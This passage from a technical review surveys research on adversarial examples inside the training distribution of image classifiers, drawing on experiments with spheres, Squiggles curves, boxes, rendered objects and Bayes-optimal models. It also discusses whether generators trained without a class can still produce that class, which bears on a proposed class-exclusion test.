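The result depends heavily on ε/L. At a ratio of 1, an error rate of 5% becomes at least 26%, and an error rate of one in a million becomes about 9 in 100,000. For a generator trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues estimated L at between 7.8 and 10.3 for the digits 0 to 4. The largest change they tested was 3, so the ratio was below 0.4. If L is 8 all the way along, a latent distance of 4.75 guarantees only that the images are at most 38 apart, which is more than twelve times the largest change tested. A hit can therefore be near a typical latent vector but look nothing like the image that vector produces. This matters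 little for the class-exclusion test, which needs no starting image.

Some of the theory still holds when the generator matches real images imperfectly. Fawzi and colleagues proved a version for a generator within δ of the real distribution, where δ is the average distance one would have to move images to turn one distribution into the other. The bound on the average distance to a change in the classifier's answer grows by δ. But this version allows any change to an image, so the nearby image that gets a different answer may lie outside the real distribution.

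### Are images concentrated enough?

If real images behaved like points on a sphere, any classifier with a noticeable error rate would have errors close to most images, and pixel-space attacks would need no further explanation. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* using the concentration function h(α, ε). This is the smallest possible probability that an image lies in, or within distance ε of, a set whose own probability is at least α. A classifier with error rate α is therefore wrong on at least a proportion h(α, ε) of images when an attacker can move each image by up to ε.

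Nobody can check every possible error set, so Mahloujifar and colleagues drew boxes around dense clusters of similar images and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. They compared the result with attacks on a network that Madry and colleagues had trained in 2018 to withstand them. On CIFAR-10, where each pixel value could change by up to 8 on a 255-step scale, attacks succeeded on 52.96% of images, but only 29.21% were that close to an error set of comparable size. On MNIST, attacks succeeded on 10.70% of images, and 8.28% were close enough to the error set. Concentration therefore seemed to explain most of the vulnerability on MNIST's digits, but not on CIFAR-10's photographs.

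The digits result didn't last. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces and found error sets with far smaller neighbourhoods:

| Data and size of change | Approximate size of error set | Neighbourhood found with boxes, 2019 method | Neighbourhood found with half-spaces, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
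| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| Artificial Gaussian data, 1.0 | 5% | 89.75% | 26.37% |

The last row checks the methods on Gaussian data, where the exact answer is known to be 25.95%. The half-space method came close to it, while the older method was far off. CIFAR-10 can therefore have an error set that barely grows under attack, and Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of the vulnerability on these datasets.

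Unlike points on the sphere, images vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues had already seen this in MNIST. A half-space in the direction in which the digits vary most contained 1% of the images and was on average 6.59 away from an image. Another half-space, in a direction with little variation, contained only 0.01% of the images but was on average 0.084 away. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate required.

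A good objection to these measurements is that they ignore the labels. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, considered two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The error set with the smallest neighbourhood is a half-space at the far end of one cloud, where every input is easy to classify. No sensible training method would get these easy cases wrong and the difficult ones right. Zhang and Evans therefore used a version of CIFAR-10 in which many people had labelled each test image, and considered only error sets whose labels were about as uncertain as the labels of images that real classifiers get wrong.

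This reduced the highest possible accuracy under attack from about 90% to about 82%, for a classifier with an 8% error rate on ordinary images. The best network at the time reached 66%, and even the 71% in Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 study is well below this more realistic limit. If classifiers' errors tend to be images that people disagree about, many of the class-exclusion test's hits may be ambiguous too.

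Later theory specified more exactly when errors are unavoidable. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that whether a robust classifier exists depends on whether the data are concentrated on small-volume parts of the input space. This kind of concentration is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure, in which small sets have large neighbourhoods. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calls a distribution localised if almost all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. Localisation violates the assumptions behind the claims that adversarial examples are inevitable, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

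These points undermine the inference from the latent-space bound to the claim that every photograph has a misclassified photograph close to it in pixel space. The bound itself is unaffected, because the latent vectors are Gaussian whatever the images look like.

### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

An isoperimetric inequality shows that an error is nearby, but the nearest error may belong to a different class from the starting input. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) studied attacks they call consistent, which change the classifier's answer without changing the score that determines the true label.

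In their simplest model, both the true rule and the classifier are linear: each computes a weighted sum of the input's d entries and answers according to its sign. A consistent attack must move the input in a direction that has no effect on the true sum. It can still change the classifier's sum if the classifier's weights differ from the true ones. Let m be the correlation between the two sets of weights, and suppose inputs are Gaussian with typical length 1 and no preferred direction. The probability that a consistent attack of length ε or less exists is then

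2Φ(ε√d · √(1 − m²)) − 1.

A classifier with m = 0.99 has an error rate of about 4.5%. An attack of length 0.1 exists for about 25% of inputs when they have 500 entries, and for 99.8% when they have 50,000. For any fixed attack length ε, the probability that an attack exists approaches 1 as the dimension grows, unless the weights match perfectly.

These attacks do reach rare inputs. In the same example, the altered version of a median input is about 4.7 standard deviations from the centre in the direction of the attack. Only about two in a million random inputs are further out in that direction. Since the classifier gets 4.5% of inputs wrong, a test set would contain plenty of its errors, but hardly any this far out.

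Vilucchio and colleagues found that more training data reduces errors from consistent attacks faster than errors from unrestricted attacks. But under their assumptions, even the best possible method can't recover the true weights exactly from a limited number of examples per dimension, so some consistent attacks always remain. Exact recovery is sometimes possible if the true weights are mostly zero or take only a few values. Consistent attacks are also less common if the inputs vary mainly in one direction and the true rule depends on that direction, which fits the finding that stretched data are less prone to unavoidable errors.

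Their second model is closer to a search through a generator. A latent vector z determines the true label, the classifier sees Fz plus noise, where F is a fixed matrix, and the attacker changes z. Such an attack can exploit the classifier's weights only through F. Putting weight on features that z cannot affect makes a consistent attack less likely, because those features add to the classifier's sum but the attacker can't control them. Extra parameters can therefore help or hurt, depending on which features get the weight and which kind of error one measures. Real generators and classifiers aren't linear, so the formulas don't apply to them directly.

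## Experiments on data whose distribution is known exactly

To test whether trained networks make errors inside their own training distribution, several groups have trained them on artificial data from a known formula or program. A short calculation then shows whether an input belongs to the distribution and, in most of these designs, what its true label is. Photographs don't allow this check, because nobody knows exactly which images their distribution contains. The isoperimetric inequalities can't show whether a trained network makes any errors, because they apply only to a classifier that makes some.

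### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues designed a task in 2018 in which each input is a vector of 500 numbers, drawn with equal probability from a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3. The network has to classify the input by sphere. An input with a Euclidean length of 1 is on the inner sphere, one with a length of 1.3 is on the outer sphere, and one with any other length is outside the distribution.

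Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million different points. They tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it made no errors. By the 3/n rule, the network's error rate on each sphere is below about 3 in ten million at 95% confidence.

The next experiment was a "manifold attack", which starts from a random point, takes a step of 0.01 in the direction that most increases the loss, and rescales the result to its original length. The rescaling puts the point back on its own sphere, so it stays in the distribution and keeps its true label. The attack repeats the step and rescaling up to 1,000 times, stopping at the classifier's first mistake.

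The search found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. The outer sphere is 0.3 away, so a typical point was closer to a mistake than to any member of the other class. Under Theorem 5.1, the average distance could have been as large as roughly 0.22 at an error rate of 3 in ten million, and larger at a lower rate, so the mistakes were somewhat closer than the geometry requires.

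To see the shape of the error set, Gilmer and colleagues plotted flat slices through the centre of the spheres. The network's boundary ran almost exactly midway between the two circles in a slice along random directions, but in a slice along two directions found by the attack, the network classified the entire outer circle as inner. Such slices make up so little of a 500-dimensional sphere that none of 20 million random points fell in one.

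When the training was repeated in 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack found no mistakes. At 100 dimensions, it found mistakes at an average distance of about 0.7. The paper notes that a failed attack does not prove that no mistakes exist.

With only two classes, this search already has the form of a class-exclusion test on artificial data. All the candidates lie on one sphere, as if they came from a generator that lacked the other class, so the excluded class can't leak into them. A hit is any candidate that the network assigns to the other sphere. No one can dismiss a hit as an unusual input, because a rotation can turn any point on a sphere into any other, which makes all points equally typical.

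### Why training leaves the mistakes in place

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs, and worked out exactly where it goes wrong. This quadratic network computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are coefficients that depend on the training. It answers "outer" if the total is above 1.

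On the inner sphere the squared coordinates add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the coefficients. On the outer sphere they add up to 1.3², or 1.69, so the total is 1.69 times such an average. The network therefore classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 1/1.69 (about 0.592) and 1. If any coefficient lies outside that range, the network misclassifies a point whose only nonzero coordinate is the corresponding one.

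A random point's weight is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the wrong coefficients cancel out. Suppose the coefficients follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. About half of them are then wrong, but the total for a random inner point almost always falls between 0.74 and 0.86, below the threshold of 1. The approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use puts the error rate at about one in a billion billion. But if one coefficient is 1.4, a search can push the total above 1 by moving just over a third of the point's weight onto that coordinate.

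The quadratic network trained on an unlimited supply of points had all 500 coefficients in the right range and no errors left. When trained on only a million points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's main text gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while the caption to a histogram of the coefficients gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. A later passage agrees with the caption, putting the share of wrong coefficients at 80%. The two sets of figures may describe different training runs. Both error rates are far too low for a test on 20 million points to detect.

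More training can even introduce errors. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with coefficients that were all correct, though its answers weren't yet fully confident. With further training, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and within 1,000 steps the attack could find mistakes again. Training had made the network more confident on ordinary points but less accurate on points that would never appear in training.

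A network can also be very accurate without using most of its input. In 2,000 dimensions, a rule that uses only 38% of the coordinates can have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. Gilmer and colleagues found something similar when they trained a quadratic network with half the hidden units needed for perfect accuracy. Its estimated error rates were 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

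### Curves that cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats point out that nobody can look at an input from the spheres data, a list of 500 numbers, and tell whether a mistake on it is blatant. Their own dataset, Squiggles, avoids this problem because each input is a drawing of a curve, and the network's task is to determine whether the curve crosses itself.

The drawing program starts from a latent vector whose 1,200 entries set the size, frequency and phase of 300 waves. It adds the waves to form a curve and marks 100 points along it. One routine joins the points with straight lines and checks whether any of them cross, which determines the true label. Another shades a 60-by-60-pixel image according to each pixel's distance from the nearest point. The drawing steps all have usable gradients, so an attacker can run gradient ascent on the latent vector.

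In 2022 Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a common type of image network, on 66 million of these drawings without repeating any. That is about 55 times the size of ImageNet's training set. The network labelled 98.75% of 98,304 test drawings correctly. The task needs a lot of data, since the same network reached only 89.35% with about 33,000 drawings and 97.95% with about two million.

They then searched the latent space around each test drawing, recomputing the true label of each drawing the search produced. They tried nine limits on the search distance, from 0.01875 to 4.8. The most damaging limit, 0.075, reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 94.8%. A pixel-space attack whose changes were very hard to see reduced it to 12.86%.

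Kindermans and Staats also measured how difficult the misclassified drawings were. They judged a drawing's difficulty by the smallest latent step they could find that changed its true label. They chose the step's direction using a second network, trained on curves from a different formula, so that the first network's faults were less likely to distort the measurement. About 6% of ordinary drawings were within 0.01875 of a change in true label, compared with 53% of the drawings that the first network got wrong in the ordinary test.

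The mistakes from the latent-space search fell between these groups. Many of them look ambiguous because the curve has a near miss or a tiny loop that a person could easily misjudge. Mistakes from the pixel-space attack were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary drawings, and the crossing is often obvious. A few mistakes from the latent-space search were also relatively far from the boundary, and Kindermans and Staats accept that these could be truly adversarial.

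They also tested the off-manifold explanation by adding random noise to the training drawings. Accuracy under pixel-space attacks of the same size then rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They argue that the noise had widened the manifold to include the attacked images. However, the noise they added has a length of about 4.8, and almost never less than 4.5, whereas the attack changes an image by only 0.15. If the attack starts from a clean drawing, the resulting image has a higher density than nearly any noisy training image, but it lies outside the typical set, so training would almost never have included anything like it. The experiment shows that noise makes the network much more stable, but it is weaker evidence about where the attacked images lie.

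At 120 by 120 pixels, the network's accuracy was 99.59%, and the best latent-space attack lowered it only to 98.62%. The network became more vulnerable to pixel-space attacks at this resolution, unless its training included noise.

A tester could exclude a class from Squiggles by discarding every curve that crosses itself. The labelling routine can do this during the search, and any remaining curve that the classifier labels "crosses" is then a hit. Leakage is again impossible, except for curves that cross themselves between the 100 marked points. But a curve can come arbitrarily close to crossing itself, so many of the hits would probably be curves that almost cross. It would therefore be sensible to report each hit's distance from the true boundary between the classes.

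### Boxes in 20, 100 and 500 dimensions

*In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports much more damage from latent-space search. An earlier version, *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues), describes the designs in detail. The networks discussed here are all of types that existed by 2021.

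In the simplest experiment, every coordinate is a random number between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, so any single coordinate is enough to tell the classes apart. Madan and colleagues trained five-layer networks on this task and kept those with an accuracy above 99%, except in two cases where the training set was too small to reach that accuracy.

Madan and colleagues search for errors with CMA-Search, which uses covariance matrix adaptation, an evolution strategy that moves and stretches a cloud of candidate inputs. The cloud starts around an input that the network classifies correctly. After each round, it moves towards the candidates for which the network gives the correct class the lowest probability. The search stops when the network misclassifies a candidate or, for the boxes, after 1,500 rounds. They describe the search as confined to the training distribution,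 although their published algorithm has no step that rejects candidates outside it. The attack rate is the proportion of correctly classified starting points from which the search finds a misclassified input. They measured it on 1,000 starting points and averaged over ten repeats.

The attack rate was close to 100% until the training set became very large. A robust network needed almost a hundred times as much data in 100 dimensions as in 20. In 500 dimensions, even 10 million training points were not enough.

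The dimension may matter so much because, in high dimensions, a training set is very unlikely to contain the points that would correct a network's mistake. Suppose a network averages the coordinates and answers "upper box" if the average is above 5, although the threshold should be between 10 and 20. In 20 dimensions, about one lower-box point in 33,000 has an average above 5. A training set of 100,000 contains about 50,000 lower-box points, so it would probably include one or two of these, and training on them would push the threshold up. In 100 dimensions, the chance is about one in ten billion billion, so a training set would almost certainly contain no such point and the threshold would stay where it was. A search could still find a mistake by raising the coordinates together.

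The real networks are more complicated than this, but their mistakes seem to lie in a similar place. Madan and colleagues plotted flat slices through the starting points and the mistakes. They saw a region of correct answers around a starting point, then a continuous region of mistakes, and then the edge of the box. They concluded that the networks were wrong about where the class ends, rather than making isolated errors throughout it.

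The boxes are slightly weaker evidence than the spheres because points near a box's corners are unusual in a way that doesn't depend on the network, even though all points in the box have the same density. In 100 dimensions, a point whose coordinates average 5 is nearly nine standard deviations from the average expected from random sampling, so it is in the support but far outside the typical set. A class-exclusion test would search one box for points that the network assigns to the other, and a careful tester would also limit the average and spread of the coordinates.

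Networks trained on the same amount of data sometimes differed greatly. To find out why, Madan and colleagues took one robust network, trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, and varied one source of randomness at a time.

| What changed | Average attack rate |
|---|---|
| Only the random draws in CMA-Search | 14% |
| The randomness in the training procedure | 22% |
| The sample of training points | 8% |
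| The network's starting parameters | 99% |

The starting parameters therefore mattered far more than the sample of data. Finding no errors in one network is only weak evidence about another network, even one with the same design and training data.

They also tried to repair a network by adding 20,000 of its mistakes to a training set of 100,000 points in 100 dimensions and retraining, but the attack rate stayed at 100%. They had expected this, reasoning that the mistakes come from the same distribution and so amount to slightly more data. That explanation is incomplete, because 20,000 points chosen by a search are very different from 20,000 random ones. Another possible reason is that they added the mistakes only once. The usual form of adversarial training keeps searching for new mistakes as the network changes, and this experiment didn't test that.

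### Rendered objects

Madan and colleagues then applied CMA-Search to images of objects. They rendered 40 three-dimensional models from each of 11 categories, each model under 1,000 random combinations of camera and lighting, for a total of about half a million images. Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position, the point it faces and its field of view. Each scene has up to four lights, and eleven numbers describe each light. All the objects have the same plain material and background, so a network can't rely on colour or scenery.

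The search starts from the settings of a correctly classified image and changes only the camera or only the lights, for at most 15 rounds. The object stays the same, so the true label does too. For a ResNet18, a smaller relative of the network in the Squiggles experiment, the search found a mistake in 71% of cases by changing the camera and in 42% by changing the lights. On average, the camera moved by 1.83% of its range and the lighting changed by 6.52%.

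These networks were not very accurate to begin with, which is the main objection to the result. Seven networks, including three transformers (a newer design that splits the image into patches), had the following scores:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Mistake found by changing the camera | Mistake found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
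| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT (transformer) | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |

If a network is wrong about a quarter of all images, five random images will include at least one mistake about 76% of the time, so finding a mistake in the distribution of such a network requires no search. CMA-Search tended to succeed more often against less accurate networks. The most accurate network was the hardest to fool by changing the camera, and the three transformers, which were the least accurate, were the easiest.

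The objection does not apply to how close the mistakes are to correctly classified images. Moving the camera by 2% of its range barely changes what a person sees, so a network that had learned to recognise the object should rarely change its answer. Madan and colleagues also plotted the camera settings of misclassified images and found no clear pattern, such as mistakes clustering at odd angles. The mistakes therefore appear to be common and scattered among the correct answers. This is a weakness, but a different one from the rare, hidden errors found in a nearly perfect network in the spheres experiment.

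The known label is also limited here, because the renderer records which object is in the scene even if the picture doesn't show enough to identify it. Two objects in different categories may look alike from below in poor light, and then even a perfect viewer would sometimes be wrong.

To exclude a class such as cars from the renderer, a tester would only need to remove every car model. The tester could then search the camera and lighting settings of the remaining objects for images that the network labels "car". This search would hardly be worth doing with the ResNet18. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the ten wrong classes, it would label about 2.5% of random images without a car as cars, so random sampling would find many of these errors. The test would be more informative with a network that is right 99.9% of the time.

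Madan and colleagues extended the search to ImageNet photographs by using a learned model to show each photograph from a slightly different viewpoint. Small changes of viewpoint caused mistakes in both a ResNet18 and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They left out the blurry images that the viewpoint model sometimes produced, but they acknowledge that they can't be sure the others are in the distribution. The 2025 version reports similar findings on another image collection, Co3D.

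### Comparison with the best possible classifier

If the data's distribution is known exactly, it may be possible to compute the Bayes-optimal classifier, which assigns each input to the class most likely to have produced it. No classifier can be more accurate on average, so comparing a network with it helps to decide which of the network's faults come from the data and which come from training.

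*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes when classifiers can have adversarial examples if every input has one true label. An optimal classifier has none inside the support, but it can have them outside, where the data don't constrain its answers. A suboptimal classifier may or may not have them inside the support. An in-distribution adversarial example on such data therefore always means that a better classifier was possible.

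*A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2021) made this comparison on realistic images. Richardson and Weiss fitted a statistical model to each class of face photographs and handwritten digits, then generated new images from the models. Each model is a collection of flat patches, and within a patch, images vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in all the others. Because the models give the probability of any image, the optimal classifier only has to compare the image's probabilities under the two classes' models. In 15 tasks, such as telling smiling faces from unsmiling ones, its accuracy was close to 100%.

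Richardson and Weiss proved that whether the optimal classifier withstands pixel-space attacks depends on the symmetry of the two classes, whatever the dimension. If both classes have the same small variation away from their patches, an attacker must move an image about halfway to the other class. If one class hardly varies in some direction and the other varies widely, a tiny step in that direction makes the image very improbable for the first class but leaves it plausible for the second. The optimal classifier then correctly changes its answer, but this counts as vulnerability under the prediction-change definition they use.

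The symmetric datasets avoid the problem, so trained classifiers were tested on them. For smiling faces, the average change needed to alter the optimal classifier's answer was 3.14, which is plainly visible. For a convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time, it was 0.86, which is almost invisible. The same pattern held in all 15 tasks. Adding layers or filters didn't help, and neither did increasing the training set to a million images.

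This weakness depended partly on the learning method. A support vector machine is an older kind of classifier that tries to leave as wide a gap as possible between the classes. A version that can draw curved boundaries, trained on the same images, was harder to fool than the convolutional network. Fooling it on the smiling faces took an average change of 2.23. It was also harder to fool on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, though its accuracy there was 7% lower on average than the network's.

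Richardson and Weiss state that all the adversarial examples in their setting are off the manifold, so their results are not direct evidence of errors inside the distribution. The results show, however, that a network with nearly perfect accuracy can learn a much worse boundary than the data allow, which undermines the idea that geometry alone explains the fault.

Their models would suit a class-exclusion test very well. In the task of telling 2s from 7s, for example, a tester could switch off the model for 7s and use the model for 2s to search for typical images that the network labels "7". The tester could then run the optimal classifier on each hit. If it also labels the image "7", the image is ambiguous, and the hit does not reveal a flaw in the network.

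### Why the results differ

On the spheres and the boxes, searches found errors in nearly perfect networks. On Squiggles, a search inside the distribution found few errors, and most of those were hard cases. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Training examples | Accuracy before the search | Extent of the search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres, 500 dimensions | 50 million | No mistakes in 20 million | Up to 1,000 steps anywhere on the sphere | Mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 |
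| Squiggles | 66 million | 98.75% | Small latent distances | Accuracy of 94.8% |
| Boxes, 100 dimensions | 100,000 | Over 99% | Up to 1,500 rounds | Mistakes from every starting point |
| Rendered objects, ResNet18 | About 500,000 | 75% | Up to 15 rounds | Mistakes from 71% of starting points |

The most important difference is probably the amount of data relative to the dimension. The spheres and boxes fill all or nearly all of their dimensions, and the experiments with boxes show how quickly the need for data grows with dimension. A Squiggles image has 3,600 pixels but depends only on the positions of 100 points, so the images can vary in at most 200 independent directions. The network had more examples and a smaller space to cover. The comparison is rough, because detecting a crossing is harder than measuring a length.

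The amount of training data may also explain why Gilmer and colleagues found no errors below 100 dimensions while Madan and colleagues found many at 20. Madan and colleagues credit their search method, saying that gradient-based searches find such errors only above about 60 dimensions. But Gilmer and colleagues trained their networks on 50 million points, far more than the 100,000 at which some of the 20-dimensional box networks were already robust. Running CMA-Search on the low-dimensional sphere networks would show whether the gradient attack missed errors.

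The Squiggles search was also limited. Two random latent vectors in that experiment are typically more than 50 apart, so a limit of 0.075 covers only a tiny neighbourhood of each drawing. Larger limits reduced accuracy less, which shows that the search was imperfect, because a larger neighbourhood contains every mistake in the smaller one. The attack pushed the network's answer away from the original label without checking whether the true label changed too. With a larger limit, it often changed both, or moved to a drawing that was easier to classify. The figure of 94.8% is therefore the accuracy after one imperfect search, and a better search might have lowered it further.

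Recomputing the labels has the opposite effect on the results. The search can't change an input's true class on the spheres, in the boxes or in the renderer, so those labels don't need recomputing. On Squiggles, it can change the class by adding or removing a crossing. Without recomputation, each case where the network correctly changed its prediction would have counted as a mistake, and the network would have looked far more fragile than it was.

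Whether errors lie near the true boundary also depends on the design. Madan and colleagues think in-distribution errors arise mainly because most inputs in high dimensions are close to a boundary between classes. This explanation fits Squiggles, where the classes meet, better than it fits the spheres. Every point on the inner sphere is exactly 0.3 from the outer sphere, so distance to the other class can't explain why the network misclassifies only some of them.

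*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) offers a reason why pixel-space attacks did so much more damage to the Squiggles network than latent-space ones. It proves that, for two-layer networks, a gap between the number of input dimensions and the number in which the data vary has no effect on accuracy for ordinary samples, but makes the network more vulnerable to changes that leave the data manifold. Squiggles have a large gap. When Kindermans and Staats widened it by doubling the resolution, the network became more accurate but also more vulnerable to pixel-space attacks. The spheres have a gap of only one dimension, so an attacker has almost no room outside the manifold and has to find errors on it.

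Photographs resemble Squiggles more than spheres in this respect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. However, resolution does seem to matter for real images. In one dataset from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a network fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper doesn't settle whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the images or the networks themselves.

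## Whether a generator trained without a class can still produce it

If G produces a real member of class c and f classifies it correctly, the class-exclusion test records a correct answer as an error. This matters even when it is rare, because the search looks for images that f scores highly for c, and a good classifier gives its highest scores to real members of c. Suppose c is the digit 7, G produces a real 7 once in 100,000 outputs, and f mistakes another digit for a 7 once in a million. Random sampling would then find about ten real 7s for every mistake, and a search that increases f's score for 7 could find an even higher ratio.

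The problem already arises in a published run of the test, under another name. In *Bayes-TrEx*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) present a general method for finding inputs on which a classifier has a chosen level of confidence. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on every class of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. They then trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) on every class but one. In a GAN, the generator is trained to fool a second network that tells its outputs from real images. They sampled latent vectors that were both probable under the Gaussian distribution and likely to produce an image the classifier would confidently assign to the missing class.

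It found hits for all ten digits, with an average confidence between 95% and 99%, and for nine of the ten kinds of clothing. Booth and colleagues treat the hits as misclassifications because the generator was trained without the class. But they describe some of them as thin 8s labelled "1", and as 6s and 9s of a particular style labelled "4", and remark that a person might make the same mistakes. If people read a thin 8 as a 1, the generator may have produced a 1 despite being trained without that class.

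### How a missing class gets back in

The simplest way a generator could learn an excluded class is from examples left in its training data. To exclude 7s, a tester removes the images labelled "7", but any 7 with another label stays. Booth and colleagues looked at the 84 MNIST test images that their classifier had confidently misclassified, and judged that 60 of them had the wrong label. Eight of the 84 were labelled "2", but they judged that none of the eight looked like a 2 and that five were 7s. If MNIST's 60,000 training images contain such errors at the same rate as its test images, about 30 sevens labelled "2" would remain after the removal. Any correctly labelled 1 that looks like a 7 would also remain.

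G may also produce these leftovers more often than they occur in the training set. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) compared training photographs of faces and clothes with generated ones and found that attribute frequencies had shifted. The shift was larger in small diffusion models and BigGAN than in large diffusion models with similar image-quality scores.

A generator could produce a class even if its training set contained no examples of it, because generators fill gaps between their training examples. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained GANs and variational autoencoders (which learn to compress images into latent vectors and rebuild them) on artificial images. When every training image had six dots, the outputs had four to nine. When every training image showed a disc that was either 30% or 40%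 red, the most common output was 35% red, which was not in the training set. This merging did not occur when the two values were 30% and 90%.

Diffusion models also generate samples in the gaps between clusters of training data. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) traces this to how they remove noise. A diffusion model follows an estimate of the score, the direction in which the probability of an image rises fastest. Between two clusters, the true score switches abruptly from pointing at one to pointing at the other. The network learns a smoother version of this switch, so some samples end up between the clusters. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, and found a few of its samples in the empty regions between them. When they replaced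 the learned score with the true one, these samples disappeared.

Samples between clusters became rarer with more training data and when the clusters were farther apart. In a two-dimensional grid of clusters, these samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. A generator trained without a class is therefore most likely to produce it if the class lies between two similar classes that remain in the training data. For example, a shape partway between a 4 and a 7 might look like a 9.

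Guidance can also work when the gap in the training data is much wider. Deschenaux and colleagues, who produced slight smiles from a model trained only on clear cases, also trained a model on images of a white circle, always in the left or right fifth of the picture. When they guided it towards both sides at once, an average of 78% of the outputs had the circle in the middle three-fifths. Without guidance, a model trained on people with clearly blond or clearly black hair produced only 28 intermediate images out of 10,000, most of them showing brown hair. A tester who uses f for guidance might recover a missing class even better, because f was trained on real examples of that class, whereas Deschenaux and colleagues' guiding classifiers were trained only on the extremes.

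Deschenaux and colleagues also describe earlier work by Zhu and colleagues (2023), who used a few reference images to steer a diffusion model trained on dogs into producing human faces. This makes it harder to dismiss the first explanation in the faces proposal, that the generator really has produced faces.

A generator can also produce a missing class by combining familiar parts in a new way. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on images in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon each appeared at most once, and about 5% of its outputs contained two of the same shape. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some with six to eight fingers. Zhao and colleagues trained generators on images of some of the 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. When the training set contained 10 or 20 numbers, the generators produced almost exactly those numbers, but with around 100,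 they produced many others as well. Using larger networks, or halving or doubling the number of images, did not change this in their GAN experiments.

*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) reports that autoencoders trained on nine of the MNIST digits could often rebuild the tenth. The problem was worst for 1, 4, 7 and 9, possibly because other digits contain all their parts. These digits, including the 7 in the digits example, are therefore among the harder classes to exclude.

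It may be impossible to keep a generator from producing a class left out of its training without making the generator worse. Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018), in *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, trained 187 autoencoders on MNIST digits and tested which images each could rebuild accurately. The first autoencoder to rebuild 99.5% of the digits could also rebuild about 30% of a collection of handwritten mathematical symbols. The first to reject 95% of the symbols could rebuild only about 60% of the digits. The best compromise rebuilt 95% of the digits and about 10% of the symbols.

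A model that can rebuild a symbol may rarely draw one unprompted, so these results don't measure leakage rates. But a search could still find symbols that the generator rarely draws. Cherti et al. deliberately looked for leakage in *Out-of-Class Novelty Generation*. They held out whole classes, tried many types of generator, and found designs and settings that produced new kinds of object. How much a generator leaks therefore depends partly on its design and settings, not only on its training data.

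The last way to make a generator produce a class it wasn't trained on is to search for a suitable latent vector, which can still look typical. The attack in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* started with 128 target pictures, including faces, shoes and handwritten characters, and adjusted a latent vector until the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 resembled the target. A penalty kept the average, spread and shape of the vector's entries close to those of a Gaussian draw, and every vector passed a statistical test for normality. The typical pixel error was about 6% of the brightness range with 512 latent entries and about 10% with 100. Generators that take a class label were no safer, whichever label the defender chose.

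Such a test checks whether the vector's entries look like Gaussian draws as a group, but it cannot detect an unusual direction, because a Gaussian distribution favours no direction. The attack failed against GANs trained on digits with coloured backgrounds, which the paper attributes to the lack of variety in those images. GANs with a different architecture were harder to attack even when trained on CIFAR-10. These results are mildly reassuring for a digit generator, but a 7 is far more similar to the other digits than a shoe is, so a generator trained without 7s may still be able to produce one.

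### Leaving a class out or removing it later

All of these leaks can happen in a generator trained without the class. Removing a class after training is generally less complete than leaving it out from the start, since the generator has already learned to draw it. A generator that was trained on every digit but is never given the label "7" when generating images has the same weakness, because training on 7s shaped the parameters it uses for every other digit.

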